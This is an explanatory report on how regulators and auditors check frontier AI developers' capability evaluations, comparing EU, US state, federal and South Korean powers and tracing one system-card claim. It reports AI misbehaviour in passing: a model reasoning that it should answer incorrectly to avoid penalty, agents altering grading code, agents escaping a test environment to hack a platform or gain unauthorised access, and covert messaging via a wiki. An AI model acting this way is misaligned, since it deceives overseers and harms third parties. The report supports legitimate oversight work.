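# Checking AI Developers' Compliance from Their Documents or by On-Site Inspection

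## What developers must document and how it can be checked

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They test each new model for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into protected computer systems, and they record the results. They first did this voluntarily, but laws in the European Union, California and New York now require them to document the work. An authority can check whether a developer has complied by reading the documents, demanding the records behind them, testing the model, or sending people to the developer's offices. How much each method can establish depends on the steps a developer takes between running a test and publishing a statement about it.

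### From a test to a published conclusion

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with large-scale harm, or carry it out by itself. It starts from a threshold, the level of ability at which the developer has promised to add safeguards or hold the model back. Developers define these thresholds in words. OpenAI, for example, classes a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if the model meets either of two conditions, one of which is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Testers can't test such a condition directly, so they build smaller tests that they can score.

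In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that could meaningfully help a person with basic laboratory training to make a known pathogen. Its team writes 100 questions, each describing a laboratory procedure that went wrong and asking why. Twenty biologists answer them and get 55 per cent right on average, and the team decides that a model scoring lower than the biologists is below the threshold. The team then tries to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. It switches off the filters that block dangerous answers and runs every question ten times in each of three set-ups: the model alone, the model with detailed instructions, and the model with those instructions and a search tool. This produces 3,000 transcripts, each a full record of what the testers gave the model, what it wrote and what it did. A second model marks every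 answer right or wrong, and staff check a hundred of the marks by hand. The average scores for the three set-ups are 31, 38 and 46 per cent. The developer publishes these three figures in a table, below a sentence stating that the model remains below the threshold.

A reader of that table cannot tell which draft questions the team discarded, or whether it set the 55 per cent mark before or after seeing the scores. The scores might be low because the model knows little biology, or because the team put little effort into elicitation. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a reporting standard for such tests, drawn up with the help of 23 experts. They ask developers to state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the spread of the results, how closely human graders agreed, and what result would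 have proved the conclusion wrong. They write that model reports frequently omit basic details of method. They also warn of developers who report results only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

Marking discards the most information, because it reduces a run that can take thousands of steps to a one or a zero. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of transcripts from tests of AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, and compared them with the findings of specialist testing organisations. Some faults raise scores, as when an agent finds the answer on a web page or alters the code that marks it. Others lower scores, and these matter more in a safety test because a score that is too low produces a false "below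 threshold" result. Refusals and runs in which a tool broke count as failures, and in some tests tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. A scoring bug in one set of tasks understated the result of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 per cent. In another test, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that performing too well would bring a penalty and that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly". Kirgis and colleagues concluded that faulty and ambiguous tasks led an airline customer-service test to understate agents' performance by nearly 50 per cent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports an error in the opposite direction in the same family of tests, where one agent's worked examples contained real test questions. The researchers found this in the logs after they had finished evaluating the agent.

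Few teams can read 3,000 transcripts. Software can search and summarise them, but someone still has to check what it flags. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends sampling transcripts, either at random or by selecting a mix of passes and failures, borderline cases, runs that hit a limit, and suspiciously fast successes. Selecting them this way requires access to the complete set, which outsiders rarely have.

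The last step, drawing a conclusion from the table of results, is a judgement that in practice rests on several tests. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists under biology an exercise in which experts probed the model for harmful help, two trials of how much the model helped people with a task, and automated tests for two different thresholds. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 does not cross its threshold for automated AI research, since the model did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. It also placed Claude Mythos 5 below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". If Anthropic had published only its conclusions, readers could not have told that the second judgement was closer than the first.

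### Which documents are public

Before any particular test, a developer publishes a safety framework, which sets out the risks it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and how it acts. The system card comes out with a model and describes its tests and safeguards. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to the blogger thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, made the safety framework compulsory for large frontier developers. It also introduced the transparency report, a public statement that a developer must issue by the time it releases a new model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information satisfies the requirement. Developers may remove trade secrets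 and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act requires identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's starting date as 1 January 2027.

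Other documents go only to an authority. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This includes models that the public has never seen and that have no system card. Developers file the summary confidentially through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

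The most detailed filing is the one required by the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary text that developers can follow to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the most capable models, an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also submit a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market, and may remove from it only what national security law requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the same text, lists what the report must contain. Signatories must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. They must supply all relevant evaluation results, the elicitation and scoring methods, and at least five random samples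 of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They have to publish a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

Five samples may be too few to reveal a fault. If a fault had spoiled one in twenty transcripts in the hypothetical biology test, five random transcripts would include a spoiled one with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23 per cent. With fifty transcripts, the chance would be about 92 per cent, and the AI Office can ask for more than five. Both figures assume that the reader recognises the fault on sight and that the developer, which draws the sample, does so at random.

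### Four levels of checking

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its safety framework and comply with it, so a regulator has to check more than publication. It may need to establish whether a document exists, whether the documents agree with each other, whether the developer did the work they describe, and whether that work was sound enough to support the conclusion.

Desk review, which means reading what the developer has published or filed, shows whether a document exists and, to a large extent, whether it is consistent. A reviewer can compare the safety framework with the system card to see whether the developer reported every test it promised. A reviewer can also catch some unsound work, such as a biology test that measures only textbook knowledge. But *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, says this kind of review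 "cannot catch implementation errors or runtime issues that only emerge during actual testing". Consistent documents can also be false. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated both the emissions data and the testing of its diesel cars.

A request for information is a formal written demand for unpublished material. It lets the regulator obtain the original logs, transcripts, code and run lists behind the report. The European Commission's power to make such requests began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the invented case, the regulator could now recalculate the three averages, count the refusals that the marker had scored as wrong answers, and compare the dates of the runs with the release date. These checks would provide real evidence that the team did the work. But the developer chooses which records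 to send, and if it left out a fourth set-up that scored 60 per cent, the regulator would see no gap.

Testing the model remotely, through a connection that lets outsiders send it questions, avoids that dependence on the developer's records. If the model scores 60 per cent when the regulator's own testers ask the same questions, the published conclusion is doubtful whatever the documents contain. The Frontier Model Forum reports that repeating a developer's test often exposes subtle problems, such as an unnoticed bias in the scoring method or a model's strong sensitivity to small changes in wording. An exact repeat needs a near-identical model version and the original prompts and marking rules, and even then the model's answers vary from run to run. A remote test also cannot show whether the developer ran its own test carefully, since a careless team can still get a correct result.

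During an on-site inspection, people acting for the regulator can check both whether the work was done and whether it was sound. They can search the developer's run database for tests missing from the report, choose transcripts themselves, question the engineer who set up the marking, and watch staff repeat a test. However, inspectors see only the systems they know to ask about, and a developer intent on deceiving them can prepare for an announced visit.

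The visitor's authority also matters. An inspector with legal powers acts for the state, so the developer does not choose the inspector and cannot lawfully refuse a demand within those powers. A third-party auditor paid by the developer works under a contract. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that these contracts are usually bespoke, that the public rarely sees their terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's and so may see more than an inspector or auditor, but embedded evaluators have so far worked by agreement, not under legal order.

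### The AI Assurance Levels

Assurance is justified confidence that a claim of compliance is true. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer justifies.

| Level | Time | Access | Confidence claimed | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Remote access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some non-public information about that system; key staff | No glaring problems in what the auditors examined, with heavy reliance on the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
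| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the model's inner workings; samples of test logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff from several teams | Conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence; auditors can catch cherry-picked results | Problems in areas they did not sample; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; any system, process or decision; all relevant staff | The conclusion is highly likely to be true; most concealment would come to light | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
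| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; several independent audit teams; inspections at short notice | The conclusion holds even against a well-resourced company that is trying to cheat | Wholly new methods of evasion |

The AAL scale does not correspond one-to-one with the four levels of checking. A desk review of public documents falls short of even AAL-1, which assumes remote testing and access to some confidential information. Auditors already interview staff and read internal records at AAL-2, but unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues also rate confidence in the company as a whole, because an audit can correctly assess a flagship product and miss a riskier model that the developer uses only internally.

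They considered AAL-1 achievable at the time and recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, though they thought both levels might become so in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. The confidence attached to each level is their own judgement, not a measured rate of detection, and some of them work at organisations that carry out such assessments. In their example of an AAL-2 finding, the auditors reproduced the developer's own capability tests and concluded that the developer followed its release procedure for that model. This is close to what a regulator checking a system card would want to know.

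## What the law lets regulators read, request and enter

A regulator's statute determines which of these checks it may make. In the European Union, the European Commission can demand a developer's unpublished records and test its models. The rules for models don't let Commission officials enter a developer's offices, but a 2026 amendment lets them do so when checking a product the developer has built on its own model. California and New York rely on filings, Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, and South Korean officials may visit developers. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments and general consumer-protection powers.

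### What EU law makes developers write and file

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. A general-purpose AI model is a trained network that can do many kinds of task, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An AI system is a product that people use, such as ChatGPT. Dangerous capability evaluations fall under the rules for models. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models, which the act calls models "with systemic risk", to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Only the Commission enforces these duties, through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most AI systems.

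Article 53 also requires every developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The developer keeps this documentation and gives it to the AI Office on request. A company that has not signed the Code of Practice therefore sends the AI Office little unprompted, apart from a notice that a model has crossed the systemic-risk threshold and reports of serious incidents. Signatories send the much fuller Model Report without being asked. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises developers to make sure their documentation is complete, current and internally consistent before the AI Office looks at it.

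Article 55 requires incident reports "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has met these deadlines. On 7 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

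### Written demands under Article 91

*Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require from developers and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The Commission must give the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission, can also prompt a request. A lawyer may reply for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for errors or omissions.

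In the hypothetical biology test, "additional information" could include all 3,000 transcripts, the marking code, discarded draft questions and the messages in which staff settled on the 55 per cent mark. It might also include an unreported fourth set-up that scored 60 per cent, depending on how the request was worded. A developer could truthfully answer a request for "the records behind the published table" without mentioning the fourth set-up. If the AI Office asked for every run of any biology test on any version of the model, a developer that gave the same answer would be leaving out required information and would risk a fine.

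Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million. Refusing an information request is itself an offence, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes Article 91 as the foundation of the enforcement system, because the AI Office cannot judge whether a developer is complying without reliable information about its model.

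### The first requests, August to November 2026

The Commission sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules for AI models. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to companies, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that there were dozens.

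Regnier described two strands of questions, one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He found that the AI Office expected companies to have their documents ready. Around the same time, the AI Office opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on other developers' models. A whistleblower could reveal a test that a developer's written answer had left out.

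The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which creates some legal doubt about whether developers must reply. Under the 2026 amendment for AI systems, a company may decline a "simple request", although any answer it gives must be correct. It must reply only if the request is made by formal decision. Under Article 91, which makes no such distinction, the developer "shall supply the information requested". Before the powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that requests "will become mandatory" from August, Agence Europe reported. A developer that ignored its letter because of the word "simple" would be taking a considerable risk.

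The first round of requests seems to have gone mainly to companies the AI Office knew less well. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). As of 13 September, Cornelißen noted, the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

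Both companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. In mid-October Euronews reported that the AI Office had judged those documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Euronews linked the requests to two incidents in the summer, in which an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays the report and adds that her own outlet had not verified it. Virkkunen did not name the companies in public. She said the AI Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, and that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

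In a further round in November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

If the Euronews account is right, voluntary disclosure by two of the best-documented developers did not give the regulator what it needed after a serious incident. The AI Office has not published its reasons, so the problem could have been anything from missing logs to an unconvincing explanation. The November questions also asked for counts and descriptions that the companies would compile themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers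 including Stuart Russell make a similar criticism of the law as a whole. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations.

### Whether the powers cover tests before release

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", so the AI Office had no power to investigate agents that escaped during a test. An unnamed Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, saying that the Commission would not enforce the act in the testing phase but that the act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests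 to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports both positions.

This dispute has limited effect on ordinary capability tests. Developers run most of them before release, but the duty to document them applies once the model is on the market, and Article 53 expressly covers the testing process and the evaluation results. The AI Office can therefore ask about the pre-release tests of any model that a developer sells in the EU. Its position is much weaker for a model that a developer uses only internally, because that model may never reach the market.

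### Testing the model

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk at EU level, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must therefore request information in writing before it evaluates a model for compliance, but not before it evaluates one for systemic risk.

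The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access the developer must then give. The Commission can ask for the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produced), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. This access may be as extensive as that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds, so that a developer could not comply with an interface too slow for thousands of runs. It can require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' work, which would keep the developer from learning the test questions and preparing the next model for them.

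The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether an expert shares ownership, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract within at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an appointment if the expert does not meet the criteria. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel.

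With access like this, the AI Office's experts could rerun the 100 biology questions with the safety filters off and with their own elicitation. The access would not extend to the developer's earlier runs or the messages in which staff discussed the threshold, because those records are not part of the model or the infrastructure that hosts it. The AI Office would have to request them in writing under Article 91. A developer that refused to let its weights leave its own machines might in practice have to let the experts work at its offices. Even there, they would have only the access to the model that the Commission's decision specified, and no right to search the building or compel an engineer to answer questions.

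By late November the Commission had not publicly reported an Article 92 evaluation, and the signatories of the open letter were still calling for it to move from information requests to evaluations. Some official testing already happens by agreement. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

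If an evaluation reveals a serious problem, *Article 93, EU AI Act* lets the Commission order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. The article also lets the Commission make binding any commitments the developer offers during a structured dialogue. The July implementing regulation allows urgent interim measures, including a block on release, before formal proceedings begin.

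### Entering the premises in the EU

None of these articles gives officials a right to enter a model developer's offices. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists the headings of Articles 88 to 94, which cover enforcement against model developers. The headings include monitoring, requests for information, evaluations and measures, but none mentions inspections. Stan writes that the EU can "inspect" models, which refers to the power to evaluate them under Article 92. The implementing regulation doesn't mention entering premises or interviewing staff either.

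The closest thing to a general power is Article 89, which lets the AI Office take the "necessary actions" to monitor model developers. The Commission could argue that this covers visits, but the argument would be weak. Since its *Hoechst* judgment of 1989, the EU's Court of Justice has required public authorities to have a legal basis for intruding on a company's private sphere, and the legislators spelled out an inspection power in detail elsewhere in the same act.

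That power is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which added Article 75a to the AI Act. During an inspection, AI Office officials may:

- enter the company's business premises in the EU;
- examine and copy books, data and other records, whatever medium they are on;
- ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers;
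- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires.

If the company obstructs the inspectors, national authorities must help them, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office must tell the national authority before an inspection, and it can bring in outside experts and auditors. A company that refuses to submit to an inspection ordered by decision faces a penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of refusal, which is up to about €2.7 million a day for the developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

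The power covers AI systems, however. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office supervises systems that run on a general-purpose model when the same provider or corporate group developed both. ChatGPT and the Claude app fit that description. The AI Office could therefore enter OpenAI's or Anthropic's EU offices to check whether these products comply with the rules for systems, such as the ban on certain uses and the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. A dangerous capability evaluation would not be a proper purpose for the visit, because it falls under the provider's duties for the model in Article 55.

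The two subjects would sometimes overlap. Since 2 December 2026 the act has banned systems that foreseeably generate non-consensual intimate images without adequate safeguards. Officials inspecting a chatbot for a breach of that ban would have good reason to examine the developer's logs of its filter tests, and those logs might also contain tests for other dangers. Article 75a restricts the use of the information to "the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act, so the wording does not prevent the AI Office from using its findings in a case about the model.

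In its 2015 *Deutsche Bahn* judgment, the Court of Justice annulled two competition inspections because the Commission had briefed its officials, before an earlier visit, about a suspicion outside that visit's scope. The same reasoning would probably apply to a visit nominally about a chatbot but in fact about a biology evaluation.

The other limit is location, since Article 75a covers premises in the EU and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Officials in a European office might still reach records held elsewhere through the company's network. In 2024 the president of the EU's General Court declined to suspend a demand for emails stored in China, which the Commission had made while visiting the Dutch and Polish offices of the scanner maker Nuctech. That was an interim ruling under a different law, the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, and it concerned employees' mailboxes,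 not an AI company's test logs.

Two other EU laws explicitly grant inspection powers. The market surveillance regulation of 2019, which covers products from toys to machinery, lets national authorities make unannounced on-site inspections and enter business premises to find evidence. Article 75a is based on these powers. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, lets the Commission enter the premises of very large platforms and search engines, demand explanations of their algorithms and data handling, question staff and bring its own auditors. A separate provision lets the Commission interview anyone who consents.

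A chatbot would come under the Digital Services Act's inspection power if the Commission designated it as a very large search engine or platform. That power would be of limited use for checking capability tests, because the 2026 amendment's preamble allows the Commission to use information gathered under one regulation for the other only if the company agrees.

### California, New York and Illinois

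SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services documents to read but no power to demand others, test a model or enter a developer's premises. The agency receives the quarterly summary of risks from internal use and reports of "critical safety incidents". These include injuries that result from loss of control of a model and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

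California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their own frameworks. To investigate such a statement, the Attorney General can use general subpoena powers that predate SB 53 to require records and testimony. SB 53 requires developers to keep the full text of redacted documents for five years, but not the transcripts and run lists behind them. If a developer deleted those records in the ordinary course of business, the Attorney General could be left with only the report.

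New York's RAISE Act requires the same documents as SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The amended act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services to collect filings and publish annual reports. The department examines banks on their premises, but the act appears to give the new office no similar power over AI developers, so its staff would work only from documents unless the Attorney General opened an investigation. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

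Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". The audit covers compliance with the same section of the law, which also requires developers to publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and their safeguards against them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes both provisions and counts SB 315 among the existing regulatory requirements for outside evaluation.

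SB 315 is unlikely to bind anyone yet. Unless its text names another date, an Illinois law passed before June takes effect on the following 1 January, which for SB 315 would be 1 January 2027.

The closest EU equivalent is the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Unlike those evaluators, the Illinois auditor examines the developer's compliance, which can include whether staff followed the framework. But the audit clause does not entitle the auditor to particular records or interviews, so access to them will depend on the auditor's contract with the developer.

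### The US federal government

Federal commitments on audits are voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, gives no agency a right to enter premises or demand records. Six of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they know what standards to audit against.

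The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can issue civil investigative demands, which courts can enforce and which can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. It sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, seeking documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. The FTC can use these demands to question staff directly, which Article 91 does not allow, but not to test a model or visit an office. Its questions must also relate to an unfair or deceptive business practice. A poor capability evaluation isn't necessarily unfair or deceptive, though a false public statement about one could be deceptive.

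Federal testing takes place by agreement with developers. Since 2024, the Commerce Department's AI institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models they volunteered.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lets regulators enter premises to check whether large AI developers meet their safety duties. Article 32 imposes these duties on developers of AI systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by decree. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, maintain arrangements for responding to incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

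Under Article 40, the minister can demand materials and order an investigation after finding or suspecting a breach or receiving a complaint. Officials may then enter the company's offices and business sites and examine its books, documents and other material. The article does not mention testing the model. As in the EU, a foreign developer's local office may hold few of the relevant records.

A company that ignores an order to stop or correct a violation risks a fine of at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. For a developer with billions in revenue, the order itself and the publicity around it would probably matter more than the fine.

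### The powers compared

| Regime | What developers file or publish | Written demands | Testing the model | Entering premises and questioning staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Technical documentation on request; incident reports; Model Reports from Code signatories | Yes, for any information necessary to assess compliance; fines up to 3% of turnover | Yes, with access up to employee level, including code and weights | No express power |
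| EU AI Act, systems built on the provider's own model | Documents that the rules for systems require | Yes, by simple request or binding decision | Yes, the AI Office can order access to the system | Yes, at premises in the EU; staff must explain records when asked |
| EU Digital Services Act | Risk assessments and audit reports from very large platforms and search engines | Yes | Access to data and algorithms | Yes |
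| California SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | Only through the Attorney General's general subpoena powers | No | No entry; testimony under subpoena |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours | Mainly through the Attorney General | No express power | No express power to enter |
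| Illinois SB 315 | Framework; annual independent audit | The audit clause creates none for the state | Depends on the auditor's contract | Depends on the auditor's contract |
| US federal government | Voluntary commitments under the White House accord, including outside auditors | FTC demands in consumer-protection cases | By agreement | No entry; sworn testimony to the FTC |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Results of risk management for systems above a computing threshold | Yes | No express power | Entry to offices and examination of records after a suspected breach or complaint |

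## Reviewing a developer's published documents

Much of a developer's documentation is public, so a reviewer can start without any special powers. The reviewer lists what the developer has to do, finds where it claims to have done it, and traces each claim to its evidence. Both officials and outsiders can do this. In February 2026, for example, a watchdog group used public documents to accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

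### Listing the duties and promises

The reviewer writes down each legal duty and each promise in the safety framework as a separate item, with its deadline. Duties under SB 53 include issuing a transparency report by the day of release and justifying any material change to the framework within 30 days. The Code of Practice requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months and to explain in a changelog how and why they changed them.

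The frameworks add dozens more promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted between 17 and 73 in each framework version it traced, including every statement from "must" down to "may". The reviewer should note the strength of each promise, since a developer can hardly break a promise that it "may" do something.

Next, the reviewer searches the system card and transparency report for the developer's claim to have met each item. Some checks end here because a document is missing or dated after the model's release. A missing test isn't always a breach. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to skip its most laborious tests, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for models that do not advance the frontier. The reviewer has to decide whether that exception applies.

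### Following one claim through a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Both names refer to the same model, with stricter safeguards in Fable. Anthropic already treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. The open question is whether it crosses the higher CB-2 threshold, on which Anthropic's claim is one sentence long: "We have determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold."

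A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team using it could design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists, whose scarcity now holds back the development of such weapons. Anthropic does not tie this definition to a test score. It sets "notable capability" marks for its automated tests, though it says those tests are necessary but not sufficient for a decision.

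The evidence comes from four main sources. In red teaming, experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated how useful it was. Frontier Design Group ran a 16-hour exercise in which biologists, each working with a specialist in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two automated tests, which Anthropic ran with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, required the model to design RNA sequences and to predict whether altered virus shells would assemble correctly.

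The card contains two incompatible statements about which version was tested. In its summary of findings, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final snapshot, meaning the finished model. Two pages later, it explains that the red teamers generally used an earlier snapshot without safeguards, and that only the automated CB-2 tests used the final one. The second account is more detailed and probably correct. The difference matters because Anthropic suspects that the earlier snapshot was somewhat weaker in the respects that kept the model below the threshold, which it says modestly reduces its confidence.

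The card is more specific about elicitation in the RNA test. Dyno had given the task to 57 people since 2018 and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model made eight attempts, with two hours of computer use and one million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes). Anthropic also tried a second condition with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports by an earlier model. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so the first condition did not show the most it could do. A reader can't tell how much of the gain came from the extra time and how much from the reports.

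The results are mixed. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's, the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, which fits the conclusion that it cannot replace the rarest experts. But the model beat the 90th-percentile human score on the RNA prediction task and passed Anthropic's threshold on the virus-shell test. In the crop-disease exercise, graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

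Anthropic resolves the conflict by judgement. It concludes that the model can't replace an expert because its original ideas are weak, its strategic judgement is poor, it misreads the literature and its technical estimates are poorly calibrated. The crop-disease result doesn't refute this, since the specialists were not necessarily world leaders and the task was defensive. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on what a few experts saw in conversations that the reader can't see.

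| Step | What the text proves | What Anthropic asserts | What the card omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Anthropic has published a definition in words | Scarce expertise is the main barrier to new weapons | Any result that would have meant the model had crossed it |
| Tests | Anthropic has committed itself to a named list of tests | Staff and partners ran them as described | How Anthropic chose the red teamers and how long they worked |
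| Model version | Two statements in the card conflict | The earlier snapshot was "representative" | A comparison of both snapshots on the same expert tasks |
| Elicitation | Nothing beyond the written description | The time and token limits for the automated tests | Scores with a larger budget but no earlier reports; the red teamers' prompts |
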